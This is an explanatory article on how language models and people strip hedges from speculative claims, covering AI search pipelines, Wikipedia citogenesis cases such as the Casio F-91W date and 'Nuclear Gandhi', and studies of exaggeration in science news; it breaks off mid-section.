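# How language models pick up their users' speculation and return it as fact

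## How a guess posted online can return as a confident answer

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of writing and answer questions by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Much of that writing comes from the public web, including text that people post on sites such as Wikipedia, Quora and Reddit. They post guesses as well as facts, often marking the guesses with "maybe" or "I think". A model trained on such a guess may later repeat it to someone else without the "maybe", and that person may post it again as fact.

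The path from guess to apparent fact has four steps:

1. Posting: a person writes a guess on a public page.
2. Collection: the page enters a corpus, which is the body of text that a model trains on or that a search tool can draw from.
3. Answering: somebody asks a model a question, and the claim appears in the model's answer.
4. Repetition: that user repeats the answer on a page that models can read.

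A claim can stop at any step on this path. The page may never enter a corpus, users may never ask the question, or a user may read the answer and post nothing.

### Training and retrieval

A post can reach a model's answer by two routes. The first is training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the training data. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It may also include data that users have permitted the company to train on. Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the rest. Reddit has sold OpenAI and Google licences to train on its posts, as Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reported.

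Training is a slow route for a guess to reach a model, because every model has a cutoff date, after which its training corpus holds nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for one released on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, so a guess posted in July 2026 cannot have reached any of them through training. An earlier post may or may not have, because a cutoff only sets the latest possible date.

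A model answering from training alone also cannot attribute its answer to a particular document, according to *RAG Collapse* (2026), Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith's paper on what happens when models retrieve their own writing. The user therefore has no source to check.

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system first fetches documents and places them in the model's input. Public products that do this over the web, such as Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT with search, go by the name of AI search. The details differ between products, but the basic procedure runs as follows:

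1. The model decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's guide for developers, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts.
2. The model writes one or more search queries. Google calls the practice of sending several at once "query fan-out": for a question about a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds.
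3. A search tool compares the queries with an index, a searchable store of pages, and returns the pages or passages that match best.
4. The system puts the returned text into the model's context window, the text that the model can read while it answers. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let the model write code that filters the results first.
5. The model writes an answer from the question and the retrieved text, sometimes after further searches.
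6. The product shows the answer, usually with links to the pages.

Druck and Smith used a very simple version of steps 4 and 5. They gave their model a question, a numbered list of titled texts, and an instruction to answer thoroughly from those texts and cite them by number. The instruction included nothing about how sure the texts' writers were.

A guess posted online could appear in an AI search engine's answers within hours, if Reddit's allegation in a lawsuit is right. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-scraping firms. Reddit alleges that it created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the post showed up in Perplexity's answers within a few hours, according to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies*. Perplexity called the suit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations over data, Bloomberg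 reported.

Restricting access to posts limits this route. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews can show a page as a supporting link only if it is in Google's search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet. Reddit is now moving to limit its posts to logged-in users, as *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes. That would presumably keep many new posts out of public indexes, but not out of the corpora of companies that pay for them.

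Users often cannot choose whether a model searches the web, and they may not notice whether it did. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 1,000 questions based on advice-seeking Reddit posts and let each model decide whether to search. GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well search more often.

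### What it means for a text to sound sure

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "I think" or "not sure, but". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many everyday statements are true to a degree and that hedges make them fuzzier or less fuzzy. Later linguists have treated hedges as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to what they say.

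"Epistemic marker" is a wider term than "hedge". It covers any wording that shows how sure a writer is or where a claim comes from, including wording that strengthens a statement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph" with "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". It also notes that people sometimes hedge out of politeness, so an "I think" on a forum may not indicate doubt. Researchers also define hedges differently, which makes counts from different studies hard to compare. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting hedges, with examples ranging from "I could be mistaken" to "I know for a fact", which most people would call the opposite of a hedge.

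Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds. Certainty inflation is a rise in expressed certainty when a person or program rewrites, summarises or repeats a text without new evidence. If a model drops the "maybe" from a forum guess because a manufacturer's notice confirms it, the added certainty is justified and isn't inflation.

It is easy to confuse whether a claim is true, how sure the text sounds, and whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A reader can judge how sure the text sounds without knowing anything about the subject. Researchers call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration, and nobody can check it from a single answer. If a model is well calibrated, for example, about nine in ten of its "90% sure" answers should be right.

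A guess repeated without its hedge may be true, but the text is still more certain than its evidence allows. A model can also misstate its own confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the confidence it expresses and the confidence readers perceive, and cites earlier findings that a model's wording often doesn't match its internal confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model would not necessarily preserve the original poster's doubts, because its confidence is separate from the poster's.

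### An invented example: the battery

In this invented example, a phone owner using a username writes on a forum on 3 March 2026, "not sure, but I think the update drains the battery". The table shows what happens to this sentence at each of the four steps.

| Step | Possible wording | What can drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posting, 3 March | "not sure, but I think the update drains the battery" | Nothing: the hedge, the author and the date all stand beside the claim |
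| Collection | Thread title "Battery after the update?", the text of the thread, "last updated 20 August" | The username, and the date of the guess itself |
| Answering, 21 August | "Some users report that the update drains the battery", or simply "The update drains the battery" | The hedge; the single author; any sign that the claim dates from March |
| Repetition, 22 August | "Don't install the update, it drains the battery" | The link to the thread, and the fact that a model supplied the claim |

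The hedge is most likely to be lost when the model writes its answer, but it can be lost earlier. If a search tool splits pages into passages, a warning such as "this is only a guess" may end up in a different passage from the claim. Conversational hedges such as "not sure, but I think" may also be easier to lose than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and found that shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common.

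Hedges do not always disappear. Goyal and colleagues studied Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments, and compared each answer with the comments it quoted. Hedging words made up 4.0% of the comments and 4.7% of the answers, while words expressing certainty were slightly rarer in the answers. On this measure, the answers sounded less sure than their sources. But the measure counts words across a whole answer and does not track individual claims. An answer could state as fact that the update drains the battery, then add that closing some apps "might" help, and the count would not show that the "might" had moved from one claim to the other.

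There is stronger evidence that references to the author disappear. In the same comparison, first-person singular words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text to 0.06%. Removing these words can also remove hedges such as "I think", and it hides how many people made a claim. In the invented example, "some users report" sounds careful, but it presents one person's guess as a report from several people. Reddit Answers does link its quotations to the original comments, where readers can find what the prose leaves out.

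A system has to select a guess before it can rewrite it. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers favoured formal comments over ones in a personal, experiential voice, even within the same thread. The battery post is informal and personal, so a formal comment that stated the same guess flatly would probably have a better chance of being selected.

The date of a guess is easy to lose because search tools report when a page was updated, while readers need to know when the comment was written. Anthropic says its search tool returns four fields with each result: the address, the title, the content and the time when the site was last updated. The author's name and the date of an individual comment survive only if they appear in the text of the page, so a reply from August could make a guess from March look recent. Searches can also turn up old posts. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits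 By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) records a search in which ChatGPT looked through one subreddit with a window of 3,650 days, or ten years. If the phone's maker had fixed the battery fault in April, the March guess, though right when posted, would have been out of date by the time the model repeated it.

A model could also learn the same sentence in training, and its answer would then have no link to the original thread. The post was published after Claude Fable 5's training cutoff but before those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so only the latter two could have learned it this way.

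### Guesses, jokes, hoaxes and inventions

The person in the example was sincere and said so, but many false claims in AI answers start differently. Some start as jokes, whose writers don't believe the claim and expect readers to notice, usually from the tone or the occasion. Others start as hoaxes, whose writers want readers to believe something they don't believe themselves. Sometimes the model invents the claim, which researchers call hallucination.

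In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) separates hallucination from human misinformation, arguing that a model has no beliefs and no intent to deceive. One of Shao's examples of hallucination is a Google AI Overview that cited an April Fool's article about "microscopic bees" powering computers as fact. For anyone tracing the claim, it seems better to class this as a joke taken out of context, since a person wrote the article and the system retrieved it.

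Researchers who plant a false claim online to see whether AI search repeats it are in effect running a hoax, and they often write the claim in a confident voice. If the claim comes back, they have shown that text can pass from a web page to an answer, but not whether hedges get lost along the way, unless their page contained one. A joke can lose the signal that it is a joke, but that signal is seldom a hedge. A claim that the model invents first appears in its answer, and can then spread in the same way as a guess.

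### One-way passage and closed loop

A guess can move from a post to an answer and go no further. The process becomes a loop only if someone posts the answer, the new post enters a corpus, and a model draws on it. In the invented example, the next search might find both the March guess and the flat warning from 22 August, which look like two sources but are one. The general name for this is circular reporting. On Wikipedia, where a publication can repeat an unsourced claim and then be cited as its source, people call it citogenesis.

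The two routes can combine. A model may answer from training, a user may post the answer, and a different model may retrieve that post the same day. Repeated many times, this feedback could also narrow the range of what models produce. In model collapse, models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy. In RAG collapse, a model retrieves text that it wrote itself, and its answers converge on one response. Both terms describe changes across a model's answers as a whole, but a single guess can lose its hedge in one pass without either kind of collapse.

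A closed loop also requires tracking a claim separately from the attitude each text takes to it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes articles that omit a false claim, reject it, endorse it, or attribute it to someone without settling whether it is true. "Some users report that the update drains the battery" is an example of the last kind. It doesn't endorse the claim, but it repeats it in full, and the next writer may keep the attribution or drop it.

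To isolate the effect of the loop, Liu ran pairs of simulated communities in which models wrote articles from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material. One community in each pair also received the previous round's articles, while the other received outside material of similar length. Both had the same steady supply of errors from outside, so a difference between them reflects the return of generated text. Druck and Smith also fed answers back, but first told a model to expand each one into an online article without changing the answer. In both experiments models do all of the publishing, so no person decides whether to post an answer or puts an "I think" back in front of it.

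## Documented cases of circular sourcing on Wikipedia and in the press

Circular sourcing existed long before chatbots. While researching *Roots* (1976), the American writer Alex Haley went to the Gambia to confirm a family story about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte, whom slavers had kidnapped. Haley told the story to a group of Gambian experts, who then looked for a griot, or oral historian, who might know it. They found Kebba Fofana, whose account closely matched the family's. It later emerged that Fofana was not a true griot and was retelling the story Haley had told the experts.

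Haley heard his own claim repeated by a witness who seemed independent. Circular reporting can also involve institutions. In the early 2000s, several intelligence agencies referred to forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and each reference could look like a separate confirmation.

### How citogenesis works

The first recorded use of the word "citogenesis" for this process is in a November 2011 strip of *xkcd*, Randall Munroe's web comic. It is a pun on "cytogenesis", the formation of biological cells. The process has four steps:

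1. Somebody adds a claim to Wikipedia without a source.
2. A writer in a hurry looks the subject up on Wikipedia and puts the claim in an article, without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. An editor who wants a source for the claim finds that article and cites it.
4. Other writers see a claim with a citation and repeat it, which gives Wikipedia more articles to cite.

Nobody after step 1 needs to act in bad faith. The editor in step 3 is doing what Wikipedia editors are supposed to do. The claim now looks better supported because it has a footnote, even though its wording may not have changed.

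Dates can expose the loop, because the claim is older than the source cited for it. In 2014, an anonymous Wikipedia editor wrote that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When others questioned this, an editor cited an article that *The Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, had published after the claim appeared. Gorman denied the story on television in 2016. The order is often harder to see, because web pages change without notice and many citations don't record when the editor read the page.

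### The release year of the Casio F-91W

Casio introduced the F-91W, a cheap digital watch, in June 1989. Wikipedia had the wrong year for a decade:

- **March 2009:** Wikipedia's article on the watch begins to give the release year as 1991.
- **April 2011:** *The Guardian* publishes secret files in which US analysts at Guantanamo Bay treat the watch as a sign of al-Qaeda training. The next day BBC News runs a feature on the watch that gives its release year as 1991.
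- **2011 to 2019:** Primary sources repeatedly confirm 1989 to people who ask, but the BBC article makes the wrong year hard to remove.
- **June 2019:** KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, publishes an article about the error. Wikipedia's editors restore 1989 and cite KSNV.

The BBC's writer probably took the year from Wikipedia, but this is a suspicion and not an established fact.

A feature article could outweigh the primary sources for eight years because of the kind of evidence Wikipedia accepts. Its rules require published sources that any reader can check, and they generally prefer secondary sources, such as news reports, to primary ones. A private reply to an editor's enquiry doesn't meet the first requirement, however well informed the person who wrote it. Without that requirement, anyone could rewrite an article by claiming to have private knowledge, but in this case it favoured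 the weaker evidence because the stronger evidence was not in an acceptable form. The deadlock ended when KSNV published an article that editors could cite, so the correction reached Wikipedia in the same way as the support for the error, through a journalist's article and an editor's footnote.

The wrong release year for Casio's F-91W watch, 1991, still circulates after being corrected on Wikipedia. Casio's product page *F-91W watches* now mentions the watch's "1989 launch", but GearMoose's undated blog post *An In-Depth Look At The Iconic Casio F-91W* calls the release date "a bit of a mystery" and gives it as either 1989 or 1991. The post mentions magazine reviews that support 1991 and a successful campaign to change the date on Wikipedia. Here the loop has added doubt to a date that the manufacturer states plainly, which is the opposite of certainty inflation.

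### Nuclear Gandhi

The watch case began with an error of unknown origin. "Nuclear Gandhi" is closer to the forum guess because it was an unsupported explanation for something players had actually seen.

In *Civilization*, Sid Meier's 1991 strategy game, the player competes against computer-controlled historical leaders. One of them, Mahatma Gandhi, may threaten the player late in the game with the line "My words are backed with nuclear weapons." Players found this funny and shared it. Meier said in a podcast interview, the Video Game History Foundation's *Ep. 8*, that the rumour of a bug came later.

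In the supposed bug, each leader has an aggression score, and Gandhi's is 1, the lowest. When a civilisation adopts democracy, the game subtracts 2, which should give −1. But if the program stores the score as an unsigned 8-bit number, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, the subtraction wraps around at zero and gives −1 + 256 = 255, the highest possible aggression.

In early 2012 a user called Tunafish posted without proof on TV Tropes, a public wiki about conventions in fiction and games, that a bug made Gandhi much more aggressive. Donovan calls the entry "fictitious" in *Evil Nuke-Happy Gandhi In 'Civilization' Is A Total Myth, Says Creator*, which suggests that Tunafish made it up deliberately, but Tunafish may equally have been guessing or misremembering. The explanation was plausible because programs do have bugs like this. Meier recalled on the podcast that a player's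 bank balance could overflow in *Railroad Tycoon*, another of his games.

The press repeated the explanation without hedging. Quartz's *This is why Mahatma Gandhi is so evil in Civilization* states, "In the original Civilization, it was because of a bug," and adds that Gandhi's fondness for nuclear weapons is not "a case of myth becoming accepted fact". The Day's *Creator of 'Civilization' looks back at one of the longest careers* dates the bug theory to a 2014 internet analysis, two years after the TV Tropes post. A reader who saw the claim in several of these places could easily have mistaken them for independent sources.

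Players then added what looked like eyewitness evidence. NZ Skeptics' *Nuclear Gandhi* (2022) notes that many people say they experienced the bug, though players could not see how the 1991 game stored its numbers. Kelsey Lewin, one of the podcast's hosts, remarked that players treat the story as a childhood memory, although it was less than ten years old. Some may have been thinking of a later game. Kotaku Australia reports that the developers of *Civilization V* (2010) gave Gandhi an overwhelming preference for nuclear weapons as a joke, so people who played that version did meet a nuclear Gandhi.

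Meier denied the story in his memoir, published in September 2020. He wrote that unsigned numbers were not the default in the C programming language, that he had not used them for leaders' traits, and that Gandhi's aggression stayed at 1 throughout the game. MicroProse, the publisher, received no complaints about such a bug. He explained that all the leaders shared one script, so any of them could make the nuclear threat players had seen from Gandhi, and that India often got nuclear weapons early because it favoured science. According to NZ Skeptics, Brian Reynolds, who wrote *Civilization II*, remembers only three levels of aggression, with the lowest as the default for every leader.

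The denial is probably right, but it rests on memory. Donovan considers the story "well and truly debunked", but on the podcast Meier was less sure than in his book. He had not recovered the original source code, which would involve a difficult transfer from an old computer, and he said he would have to check it to satisfy his own curiosity. He also said his co-author, Jennifer Lee Noonan, had researched the Gandhi meme for the book. The press coverage did not mention that Meier still wanted to check the code.

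Only some pages have been corrected. One copy of the Quartz article now carries a note that Meier has debunked the claim, but the same passage on Quartz has no such note. The entry on Gandhi in Civilization Wiki, a fan site, now begins its account with "Allegedly, there is a bug". The next sentence still states the arithmetic as fact, so anyone who copies only that sentence omits the qualification.

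The Nuclear Gandhi story is an example of circular reporting but not a clear case of citogenesis, because the claim started on TV Tropes and could spread without a Wikipedia citation.

### An inference and a percentage

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of citogenesis incidents, and two of its entries also began as guesses or unsupported claims. In one, somebody inferred a married name for the singer Poppy from emojis and added it to her article, and an editor later restored the name, citing a press article. The inference might have been reasonable in a forum comment, where the writer could have explained it, but a reader who sees only the name in an encyclopedia article can't tell that somebody inferred it from emojis.

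The other entry concerns Wikipedia's figure for the death rate in water speed record attempts, which rose from 50% to 85% without a source. A percentage can make a claim sound certain even without a word like "definitely", because readers assume that someone has counted. Checking this one would require knowing how many people had made attempts, over what period, and who kept the records. The evidence for both cases comes from reconstructions by Wikipedia's own editors, so it is weaker than the evidence for the Casio and Gandhi cases.

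### Invented names that people began to use

In 2008 a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark, a name with no basis. On 21 June 2010, four British newspapers used the name in reports that coatis were living wild in Cumbria, in northern England. *The Independent* gave it as an alternative name. *Metro* hedged the number of animals but not the name, writing that there "are thought to be ten coatis, a kind of Brazilian aardvark". The *Daily Express* dropped the word "coati" and reported "about 10 Brazilian aardvark in Cumbria". *The Daily Telegraph* attributed the news to a study, which all four papers were probably covering. The name later appeared in a University of Chicago book and a scholarly work from Cambridge.

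A false nickname, unlike a false date, can become true if people use it. In 2007, for example, a Wikipedia editor added "fluffle" as a term from parts of northern Canada for a group of rabbits. Someone removed it in 2010, and it came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. By then the word had appeared in books. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced it to the 2007 edit. People now call a group of rabbits a fluffle, so a dictionary could reasonably include the word, but the Canadian origin still has no support.

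The German journalist Andreas Kopietz made up the nickname "Stalin's bathroom" for Karl-Marx-Allee, a Berlin boulevard with tiled buildings, and added it to Wikipedia. The media repeated it. When Kopietz tried to delete the nickname, other editors restored it because it now had press citations. They could not tell his retraction from vandalism, and Wikipedia's rules gave more weight to the published articles. Kopietz eventually confessed in public, according to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, which gives the nickname slightly differently, as "Stalin's toilet".

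### How long false claims last

| Claim | First appeared | Exposed or corrected | By whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fluffle" is a northern Canadian word | 2007 | 2023 | A linguist who traced its history |
| The coati is also called the Brazilian aardvark | 2008 | 2014 | *The New Yorker* |
| The Casio F-91W came out in 1991 | 2009 | 2019 | KSNV |
| Alan MacMasters invented the toaster | 2011 | 2022 | Critics of Wikipedia, after which the hoaxer gave an interview |
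| A bug made Gandhi aggressive | 2012 | 2020 | Sid Meier's memoir |
| Dave Gorman hitchhiked around the Pacific Rim | 2014 | 2016 | Gorman, on his television show |

These claims lasted between two and sixteen years. They usually ended when someone who had looked into the claim's history or knew the facts first-hand published what they knew. Private knowledge was not enough in the Casio case, and Kopietz could not undo the Berlin nickname by editing alone. Older copies remain even after publication, as with the pages on the watch and on Gandhi.

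### Why the cases cannot show how common the problem is

A list of incidents contains only those that someone discovered. For this reason, Input calls the prevalence of citogenesis "practically impossible to know". If a list has 100 cases, the true total is 200 if people discover half of all cases and 10,000 if they discover 1%, and the list alone can't be used to tell which total is more likely.

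The list is also little help in estimating how often an unsourced claim reaches a newspaper. Input's writer, who helps to remove bad edits from Wikipedia, says most vandalism there is "blatantly obvious", and volunteers delete it around the clock. Those edits never become cases, so the recorded cases come from a small minority of false claims that were unusually successful. The durations in the table are similarly incomplete, because they exclude claims that editors removed within minutes and claims that have lasted for twenty years without anyone noticing.

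Pranks are probably more likely to be discovered than guesses. A prankster knows the claim is false and may enjoy telling the story later, as Kopietz and the creator of the toaster hoax did. Someone who made a sincere guess may never learn it was wrong, or may forget making it. A plausible guess also looks much like an ordinary edit, so volunteers have less reason to remove it. Guesses could therefore be much more common among undiscovered cases than among those on the list, though there is no way to measure the difference from the list.

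## How hedges are lost when people pass claims on

The Wikipedia cases show that people can restate a guess as fact without a model's help, but not how often they do. Studies that compare an original text with later human versions do measure how often hedges are lost, and these rates are the baseline for judging models. For example, a model that drops a third of the hedges it reads is a bigger problem if journalists drop a tenth than if they drop half.

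The best-known account of the process comes from a laboratory. In the mid-1970s the French sociologist Bruno Latour spent about two years watching biochemists at the Salk Institute in California. He and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar described the work in *Laboratory Life* (1979), where they sorted scientists' statements into five types. Applied to the invented forum post about the battery, the types look roughly like this:

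1. Conjecture: "Perhaps the update drains the battery."
2. A claim with a comment on the evidence: "There is some evidence that the update drains the battery."
3. A claim with an attribution: "One owner reported that the update drains the battery."
4. A flat statement: "The update drains the battery."
5. An assumption that nobody bothers to state: "Wait for the next update."

Latour and Woolgar called qualifying words "modalities". A statement is more readily accepted as fact when later writers drop its modalities, and less readily when they add new ones. They regarded this as ordinary scientific work, and often it is, so dropping a "perhaps" counts as certainty inflation only if no new evidence has appeared since the earlier version.

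### A hypothesis that became fact through citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, looked for that evidence across the whole literature on one medical claim. The claim, stated in many papers, is that muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are injured by it in patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. β amyloid is a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

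Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, built a network of these statements in four steps:

1. He searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 766 papers in English that might mention the subject.
2. He read them for statements about β amyloid and two related molecules in this disease, which left 242 papers.
3. He extracted each statement and the citations supporting it, 675 in all. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers.
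4. He classed 636 of the citations as supportive of the claim, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical.

Of the 214 citations to original data, 94% went to four papers with data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, and 6% went to six papers with data that weakened or refuted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Later writers left these results out rather than arguing against them.

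Review articles then multiplied the support. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next. If ten papers cite a review that cites four papers, the review creates forty two-step paths without adding data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. A single review lay on 63% of all paths in the network.

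Writers can ignore contrary data and cite reviews without removing a hedge. Hedges did disappear from a narrower claim, that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear. One paper had proposed that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the flat statement that they come first. Greenberg calls this conversion of hypothesis into fact by citation alone "citation transmutation". He found the claim about timing in 27 papers, with 37 supporting citations, nine of which led to papers that contained no statement about timing.

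Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and one used the added certainty to justify its planned work. It called the build-up "an early event", citing one paper that gave this as a hypothesis and another that gave it as a likelihood.

Greenberg studied one claim, in his own specialty, and did not test whether it was true. His citation network shows in unusual detail that a claim can lose its hedge when it is cited, but we can't estimate from one claim how often this happens in science.

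### From paper to press release to news

Journalists often learn about research from a press release, so a claim can change when a press officer writes the release and again when a reporter writes the story. *Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) examined the second change by comparing 23 press releases about genetics and cancer, smoking or obesity with 71 news stories based on them. About two thirds of the claims in the releases were at least as deterministic as those in the news, so reporters strengthened at most a third. But the comparison did not include the original papers, so a release could already have claimed more than its paper did.

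Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared all three texts. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, with the papers and 668 news stories. For studies that had found only correlations, coders placed the main claim on a seven-level scale:

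1. No statement
2. A statement that there is no relation
3. Correlation: wine "is associated with" cancer
4. Ambiguous: wine is "linked to" cancer
5. Conditional: wine "might increase" the risk
6. Possible: wine "can increase" the risk
7. Unconditional: wine "increases" the risk

A release or story counted as exaggerated if its headline and first two sentences made a stronger claim than any in the paper's abstract or discussion. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the procedure with 534 releases from eight leading journals and 582 news stories. For causal claims the results were as follows:

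| | University releases | Journal releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases with a stronger claim than the paper | 33% | 21% |
| News stories with a stronger claim than the paper | 39% | 38% |
| News stories, when the release was exaggerated | 81% | 80% |
| News stories, when the release was not exaggerated | 18% | 26% |

Most exaggerated news stories about university research followed an exaggerated press release, so reporters evidently copy a great deal. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) traces the sources of 312 news reports about one paper on processed meat and pancreatic cancer. Three texts, including the journal's press release, appeared to account for the content of more than 85% of the reports, and most reports did not name their source. If those three texts left out a caveat, most of the reports would have left it out too.

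Journalists and researchers strengthen claims too. Even when a release was accurate, between a fifth and a quarter of the stories went beyond the paper. Brechman, Lee and Cappella studied coverage of cancer genetics from 2004 to 2007 and placed the main problem between the release and the news story, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010). For clinical trials, the problem may start earlier. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, linked favourable spin in the news to spin in the conclusions of the papers' own abstracts. Sumner and colleagues would not have counted such cases, because they used the paper as their baseline.

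Some caveats survive when journalists turn press releases into news stories. For their 2016 paper, Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases and looked for explicit caveats to causal claims, such as a warning that the study cannot show what causes what. Only 14% of the relevant releases had one. When the release had a caveat, 46% of the news stories included one too, compared with 10% when it did not. Releases with a caveat were also more likely to get news coverage (63%) than those without (47%).

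These are correlations, and journalists might ignore caveats more often if every press release had one. The rates can also change. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found that press releases overstated causal claims less often after researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

### Separating dropped hedges from stronger causal claims

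The percentages in the table are not rates of hedge loss, because a reporter can move a claim up the seven-level scale without dropping a hedge. A change from "might increase" to "increases" drops a hedge and moves the claim up, but changing "is associated with" to "might increase" also moves it up, even though this adds a hedge, because the new sentence is about a cause.

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, measured certainty and causal strength separately. In one of their examples, a paper reported with confidence that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting in adolescents. A later version of the claim suggested that talking to children about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. The causal claim became stronger even though the expressed certainty fell.

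Their sample contained 800 pairs of findings, each matching a sentence from a paper with a version from a news article or a tweet. People with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field rated the certainty of each finding on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain". Certainty differed in 60% of the pairs. It rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. The share that rose was almost the same for news and tweets. Causal claims grew stronger much less often, in 14% of the news pairs and 12% of the tweet pairs.

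The 33% figure probably overstates how often people inflate certainty. Wührl and colleagues excluded pairs with nearly identical wording, in which certainty would seldom change. The raters also judged each finding on its own, so inconsistent ratings would look like changes in the text. If both versions were equally certain and only the ratings differed, rises and falls would be about equally common. The six-point gap between them is therefore a better guide to the overall direction, and it is fairly small. Reporters were no more likely to make large changes upward than downward. They presented 13% of uncertain findings as certain and 15% of certain findings as uncertain. The most common single change was from "somewhat certain" to "certain".

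### How researchers measure expressed certainty

The simplest method is to count hedging words from a list, as Goyal and colleagues did for Reddit Answers. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but it doesn't track individual claims or distinguish a "could" that expresses doubt from one that describes an ability.

Human raters can take the whole sentence into account, but they often disagree. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

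κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means no more than chance. Wührl and colleagues report an average κ of 0.20 for certainty. Two raters would get that score if they agreed on 40% of sentences when chance alone would produce 25% (0.15 / 0.75). In Belem, Wu and colleagues' *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared texts side by side with rewritten versions and judged which was more certain. Their agreement was still only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

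By contrast, Sumner and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for their 2014 study and 0.97 for their 2016 one. Their coders followed a detailed protocol that tied each level to particular kinds of wording, and spent three to four hours on each set of texts. The drawback is that the scale records only the wording, and two readers may still interpret "might" differently.

Raters disagree about how sure a sentence sounds partly because it can be uncertain in several ways. A writer may be unsure about a number ("approximately 50%"), about how widely a finding applies ("mainly observed for") or about whether it holds at all ("possibly associated with"). Suppose a paper states that a drug "possibly helps about half of patients" and a newspaper prints that it "helps some patients". The newspaper has dropped the doubt about whether the drug works but is vaguer about how many people it helps, so raters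 could reasonably differ over which version sounds surer.

Trained classifiers, programs that learn from human ratings, can cover far more text, but they inherit this problem. The best one that Wührl and colleagues trained scored below 0.6 for certainty on a measure where 1 is perfect. When they ran their classifiers on about 72,000 pairs of papers and tweets, they found increased certainty in the vast majority of the tweets, whereas human raters had found it in a third. A check of 108 machine-labelled examples showed about the same accuracy as before. Much of the difference between the machine and human results may come from the classifier, since Belem and colleagues found that programs of this type gave uniformly high certainty scores and missed changes the researchers had deliberately introduced.

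The choice of method can change the baseline a great deal. Belem and colleagues had a language model compare human-written news sentences directly with the original findings, using the same collection that Wührl's team drew on. The model detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of pairs, rather than 60%.

### What people leave out when they retell

Comparisons of published texts can't show why a hedge disappeared, because an editor may have cut it for space or a reporter may have disagreed with it. Experiments can control for this. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had 540 people listen to spoken forecasts about house prices and a retailer's revenue, then record messages passing them on. Participants could earn $20 if their messages changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the originals did. Some forecasts sounded reliable and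 others doubtful, and in one condition they differed only in phrases such as "definitely" or "possibly" and in statements of confidence.

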